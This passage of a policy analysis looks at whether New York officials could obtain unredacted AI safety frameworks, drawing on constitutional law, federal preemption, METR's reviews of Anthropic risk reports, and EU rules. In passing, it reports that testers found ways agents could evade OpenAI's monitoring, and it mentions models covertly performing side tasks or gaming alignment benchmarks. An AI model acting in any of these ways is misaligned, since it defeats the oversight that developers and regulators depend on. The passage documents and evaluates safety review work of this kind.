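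A developer might also argue that selling an AI model is ordinary business, not a government benefit for which it must give up its secrets. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), but it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. For models that might help someone make a biological weapon, New York would have a good argument that *Monsanto* is the closer precedent.

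### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and that limit can apply even when the public never sees what they say. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the West Coast considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The companies had to give the reports to the state's attorney general on request, but the law kept the reports confidential. The court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional, partly because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

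A month later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The state published those reports. Neither decision binds courts in New York, but developers would cite both.

They would have trouble using them against a demand for an existing document. A subpoena for the page with the 40-point limit doesn't make the company write anything or express a new opinion. A rule requiring the complete framework would also cover text the company had already written. The internal-use summaries do require some writing, but only about assessments the company has made.

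The compelled-speech objection is a greater threat to the duty to write and publish a framework than to officials' access to the unredacted text. A developer could argue that § 1421 forces it to discuss catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. The state would reply that the framework describes the company's own practices and that the company chooses its own thresholds. If the developer won, it could stop writing the document, and officials would have no redacted passages to request. A new rule requiring companies to assess specified risks and state their conclusions would be closer to the California law that the court blocked in *NetChoice*.

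Developers could also cite the donor-list case, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement because the state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to start investigations. That case concerned donors' freedom of association, which a testing threshold doesn't affect. Even so, DIGIT would be wise to record how it uses any frameworks it collects.

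### Unreasonable searches

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business records but gives companies limited protection against subpoenas. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand for records is generally lawful if the agency has authority to make it, the demand isn't too vague, and the records are reasonably relevant. An Attorney General's subpoena for a particular framework and its test results should easily meet this standard. The company can also ask a court to review the subpoena before handing anything over.

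A standing right to see documents on request is easier to challenge in court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because owners who refused could be arrested on the spot without a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The access clause in the 2025 text was less harsh, since the Attorney General would have had to sue before a developer paid anything. But a developer that refused still risked a penalty of up to $10 million, and the clause gave it no way to have the demand reviewed first.

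DIGIT could avoid this problem in a new rule by letting a developer challenge a request before any penalty starts to run. This would add some delay but make the rule much easier to defend.

*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) is the hardest precedent to reconcile with routine collection. The city had ordered home-rental platforms to hand over detailed data every month on large numbers of listings and their hosts. A federal judge in Manhattan blocked the law, finding that such sweeping demands probably violated the Fourth Amendment. A developer could argue that requiring every company to submit its framework is just as indiscriminate.

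The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each framework is a single document that the law requires the company to write and mostly to publish. A rule demanding all the records behind every safety test would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Confidential handling would help the state show that its demand is reasonable, but here the company objects to the demand itself, whatever the state does with the documents afterward.

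### Federal preemption in December 2026

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. President Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but it did not itself override those laws or bar states from regulating AI. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients that the order didn't preempt state law and that any challenge would need further agency action or a court case.

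The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's federal actions, published on 29 November, mentions no suit against New York.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. That theory offers little basis for refusing a request for a safety document as long as Congress has not enacted such a scheme for frontier models.

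New York's law also partly allows for future federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) suggests that clauses accepting equivalent federal standards may make implied preemption less likely. But New York's clause covers only incident reports, so it would do little to protect a rule on complete frameworks from preemption.

The most direct threat to access is a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.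 The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the laws this provision targets.

The July bill defines transparency to include a developer's disclosures "to any State" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A DIGIT rule requiring complete frameworks would fall within that definition, even if the documents stayed confidential. The Attorney General's general subpoena power would be more likely to survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws. She could still investigate a company for deceiving customers, though probably not for breaking a duty found only in the preempted part of the RAISE Act.

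In return, the bill would give federal officials some of the access that New York gave up. It would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire licensed outside assessors. The US Attorney General and a new Commerce Department official could see the assessors' unredacted reports and supporting materials on request. Refusing such a request isn't among the violations that the bill lists as leading to fines of up to $1 million a day.

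New York's Attorney General could opt in to receive the assessors' reports, but the bill is unclear about which version she would get. Under one provision, participating states receive the reports that assessors submit to the Commerce Department, which suggests the full text. Under another, those states receive the redacted copy, and only the two federal officials have a right to unredacted reports on request. She could at least ask the Commerce official to review a redaction she considered too broad, and the official would have 30 days to decide. The 2026 text has no such procedure.

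If she did receive a full report, the FOIL problem would return. The federal bill exempts reports given to the Commerce official from the federal public-records law, but doesn't mention state public-records laws.

Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. State laws that protect people more than the federal bill would remain in force. A rule giving DIGIT complete frameworks might survive, although someone would have to decide whether it was more protective than a federal system with outside assessors. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the federal bill if it hasn't passed by then.

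## What reviewers and other regulators gain from unredacted safety documents

How much New York would gain from a complete safety document depends on what the developer left out of the public version. The best evidence comes from METR, one of the two research organizations that investigated the July 2026 hack. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with access to material the public couldn't see.

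A risk report argues from test results that a company's current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so it is closer to the full assessment behind an internal-use summary than to a framework.

METR's early reviews found little of importance behind the redactions. Its reviews in the autumn of 2026 found more.

### What the full version showed about monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from their known faults was low, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models. Some measures check what a model has already done, and others, such as code review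 and isolated computing environments, are meant to prevent harmful actions.

Three METR researchers read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because the safeguards or the training were good. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

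An official with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The examples did not change the reviewers' view of the overall risk. But a model's limited ability is a poor long-term reason for confidence, since each new model is likely to be more capable, and the quality of the monitoring will matter more as models improve.

Even after reading the full internal report, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Removing the redactions can't fix that, because neither version contains the missing evidence. The reviewers worked only from that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter their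 conclusions.

Testing a monitoring system can reveal problems that are missing from documents about it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers with deep access to OpenAI's system tested it for three weeks. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. An official reading OpenAI's safety documents would have learned this only if someone at the company had noticed it and written it down.

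### Redactions that the reviewers accepted

For its first risk report, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged them on four criteria:

- their general nature and scope;
- whether the company's stated reasons were sound;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
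- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how its models differed from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the passages fit those reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the text, so readers could be fairly sure that the rest was complete.

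Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. The redacted passages explained how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, including Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR relied on them when it agreed that the finding of low risk also applied to Opus 4.1. It accepted that the details should stay secret but recommended a summary, and Anthropic then told readers what kind of information it had withheld.

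New York's duty to describe "the character and justification" of a redaction is meant to achieve roughly the same thing, but readers of a New York framework will have only the description and can't compare it with the redacted passage, as METR could.

The review also improved the rest of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, but Anthropic had fixed many of the old ones before publication. An official who comments on a complete draft might get similar improvements without going to court.

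In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labeled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security.

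The label "commercially sensitive" could matter under the 2026 text, which lets a developer redact trade secrets but doesn't include commercial sensitivity among the permitted grounds. Not everything a company would rather keep from competitors is a trade secret, and an official would have to read the passage to know whether it qualified. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

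None of the 2025 redactions, as METR described them, hid a limit that Anthropic had promised to observe. The bioweapons example in the earlier sections is a harder case than the ones METR found in that report because a redacted limit, unlike most redacted training methods, conceals whether the company kept a promise.

### Information that was never in the report

In the March review, METR learned more from asking questions than from reading the five redacted passages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the report, and several answers changed the reviewers' minds.

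One of METR's objections was that Anthropic's report gave too little information about whether the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning rewarded a model for seeking power. After Anthropic explained how it had scanned the tasks and had people check the results, METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, although staff had done a basic check of those.

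Another answer concerned a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The published results for Opus 4.6 were worrying, but Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. This slightly eased METR's concern about the model, but also made it slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

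A third set of answers weakened Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous aims because it was similar to the previous model. After hearing privately how the scale and training had changed, and looking at its own test results, METR thought the two models might be too different for the older one's behavior to offer much reassurance.

None of this was in the redacted or unredacted risk report, so a right to read one document, like the 2025 access clause, would not have revealed it. On this evidence, New York would gain more from a right to ask follow-up questions than from a right to read unredacted documents.

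Reviewers sometimes find that a company's argument is weak. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic had again shared non-public material, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Because Anthropic had already decided to publish the report, a skilled official could have reached at least part of that conclusion from the public copy.

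The same question arises with the frameworks that companies have had to publish under California's SB 53 since January 2026. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to comply and kept its longer voluntary policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticized the new document as weaker, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

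If Calvin is right, even the complete text contains no promise about internal deployment that an official could enforce. New York could object to such a framework without seeing the redacted parts, because the Act requires a detailed description of how the company decides on extensive internal use. On this point, DIGIT would do better to ask for a more specific framework than to subpoena the complete text.

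### When the company withholds most of the evidence

In its largest study of this kind, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

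METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Readers can't narrow that range because much of the evidence is missing.

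METR also compared the public August risk report with a private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

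The public sentence agreed with the company's central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But an official who read both versions would learn that Anthropic thought it might have passed the mark. This matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

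New York's redaction rules deal poorly with this kind of difference. A company that replaces a sentence with a more confident one for the public, rather than blacking it out, can argue that it has redacted nothing and so has nothing to explain or keep. The Attorney General could invoke the ban on materially misleading statements, but the company would answer that it had reported its best estimate in good faith.

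Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, according to Brinsa. That is a good reason not to publish the details, and it may be a safety reason too, since faster progress elsewhere would leave everyone less time to prepare. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from an official who won't pass them on. This is the strongest case in METR's reviews for confidential access, because the evidence mattered a great deal and publishing it could have done harm.

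Even so, reviewers with full access might still be unsure what the evidence shows. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to relying on private review. Companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. For example, a model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because it learned in training to game the test. Cotra wants the evidence made public because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others can't examine.

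Her argument applies less to the Attorney General's narrower job under New York's law. Checking whether a model scored 45 when the limit was 40 takes no new science, but deciding whether 40 was a safe limit does. For that decision, a few officials reading in private would be a poor substitute for open debate among experts.

### Staff, cooperation and other limits

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of research speed involved about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work on one question at one company. Doing the same at six companies would take about 165 weeks, or more than three people working full-time for a year. METR's staff also test frontier models professionally, while DIGIT has only recently begun hiring.

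A narrower request takes far less work. One official could compare a redacted limit with a test score in an afternoon, and a biologist could probably assess a test procedure in a few days. An office of DIGIT's size should therefore start by checking specific promises and numbers, and leave questions about a company's overall risk to people with more time.

Anthropic also cooperated by sharing its documents, answering questions and letting METR speak to its researchers, although it could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models in the autumn study. In October 2026 the company gave six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report.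 An official with a subpoena would be unlikely to get this level of access.

Most of the evidence comes from this one company. The main exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

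All four companies had volunteered, however. A developer that expects an embarrassing review can decline it, so the published cases may understate what an official would find at a reluctant company. The official might also have a harder time finding it than METR did, because METR could ask an engineer what a sentence meant, whereas a company under investigation would probably answer through its lawyers.

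### What European officials receive

European officials already receive the kind of document that New York officials could have requested under the 2025 text. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused.

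A company that signs must complete its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the European market. It must then give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days. The AI Office should therefore have the full text about a week before release, without having to ask.

The company must also send a report on each model by the day of release. It may redact only what national security laws require it to. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one at once.

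This model report covers what was left out of New York's 2025 access clause. It must describe how the company carried out its evaluations and give the results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. In the bioweapons example, the AI Office would have the framework's limit of 40 points and the model report's score of 45, so it could see that the company had broken its promise within weeks of the release at the latest.

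Companies that haven't signed the Code must still comply with the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, including by accessing its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with the $10 million that New York's 2025 text set for a first refusal.

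European officials face the same shortage of expertise as New York's, and they have sought outside help. METR lists technical assistance to the EU's AI Office among its partnerships. New York could make a similar arrangement.

The European system is weaker for models that a company never releases. Developers must send a model report only if they put the model on the European market, so a model that only the developer's engineers use may never have one. New York's internal-use summaries do cover such models, if only briefly. The AI Office also reads the documents in confidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how much it has learned from them.

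Several developers already prepare these documents, so DIGIT could use a rule under § 1429 to request a copy of whatever a developer has sent to the AI Office. This would take the developer little extra work. The developer could still object that New York's public-records law gives the copy less protection. It might also have written a different framework for Europe, and the European copy would then not show whether it had followed its New York framework.

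### California's first year

California's officials are in much the same position as New York's will be. SB 53 has no access clause, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but not complete frameworks.

| | New York, 2025 text | New York, 2026 text | California, SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete safety framework | On request | No right of access | No right of access | Sent automatically by companies that signed the Code |
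| Detailed test results | No right of access | No right of access | No right of access | In the model report, with samples |
| Permitted redactions in the officials' copy | Where federal law requires | Not applicable | Not applicable | In the model report, where national security law requires |
| Power to demand further information | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act | Article 91 |

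Even without an access clause, California's attorney general investigated the July 2026 hack and sued OpenAI about four months later. But by then OpenAI had disclosed the hack, and outside researchers had published their own account of it. An access clause would be most useful before an incident, when an official has no victim or public admission to point to and wants to know whether a company's limits are sensible and whether the company is following them.
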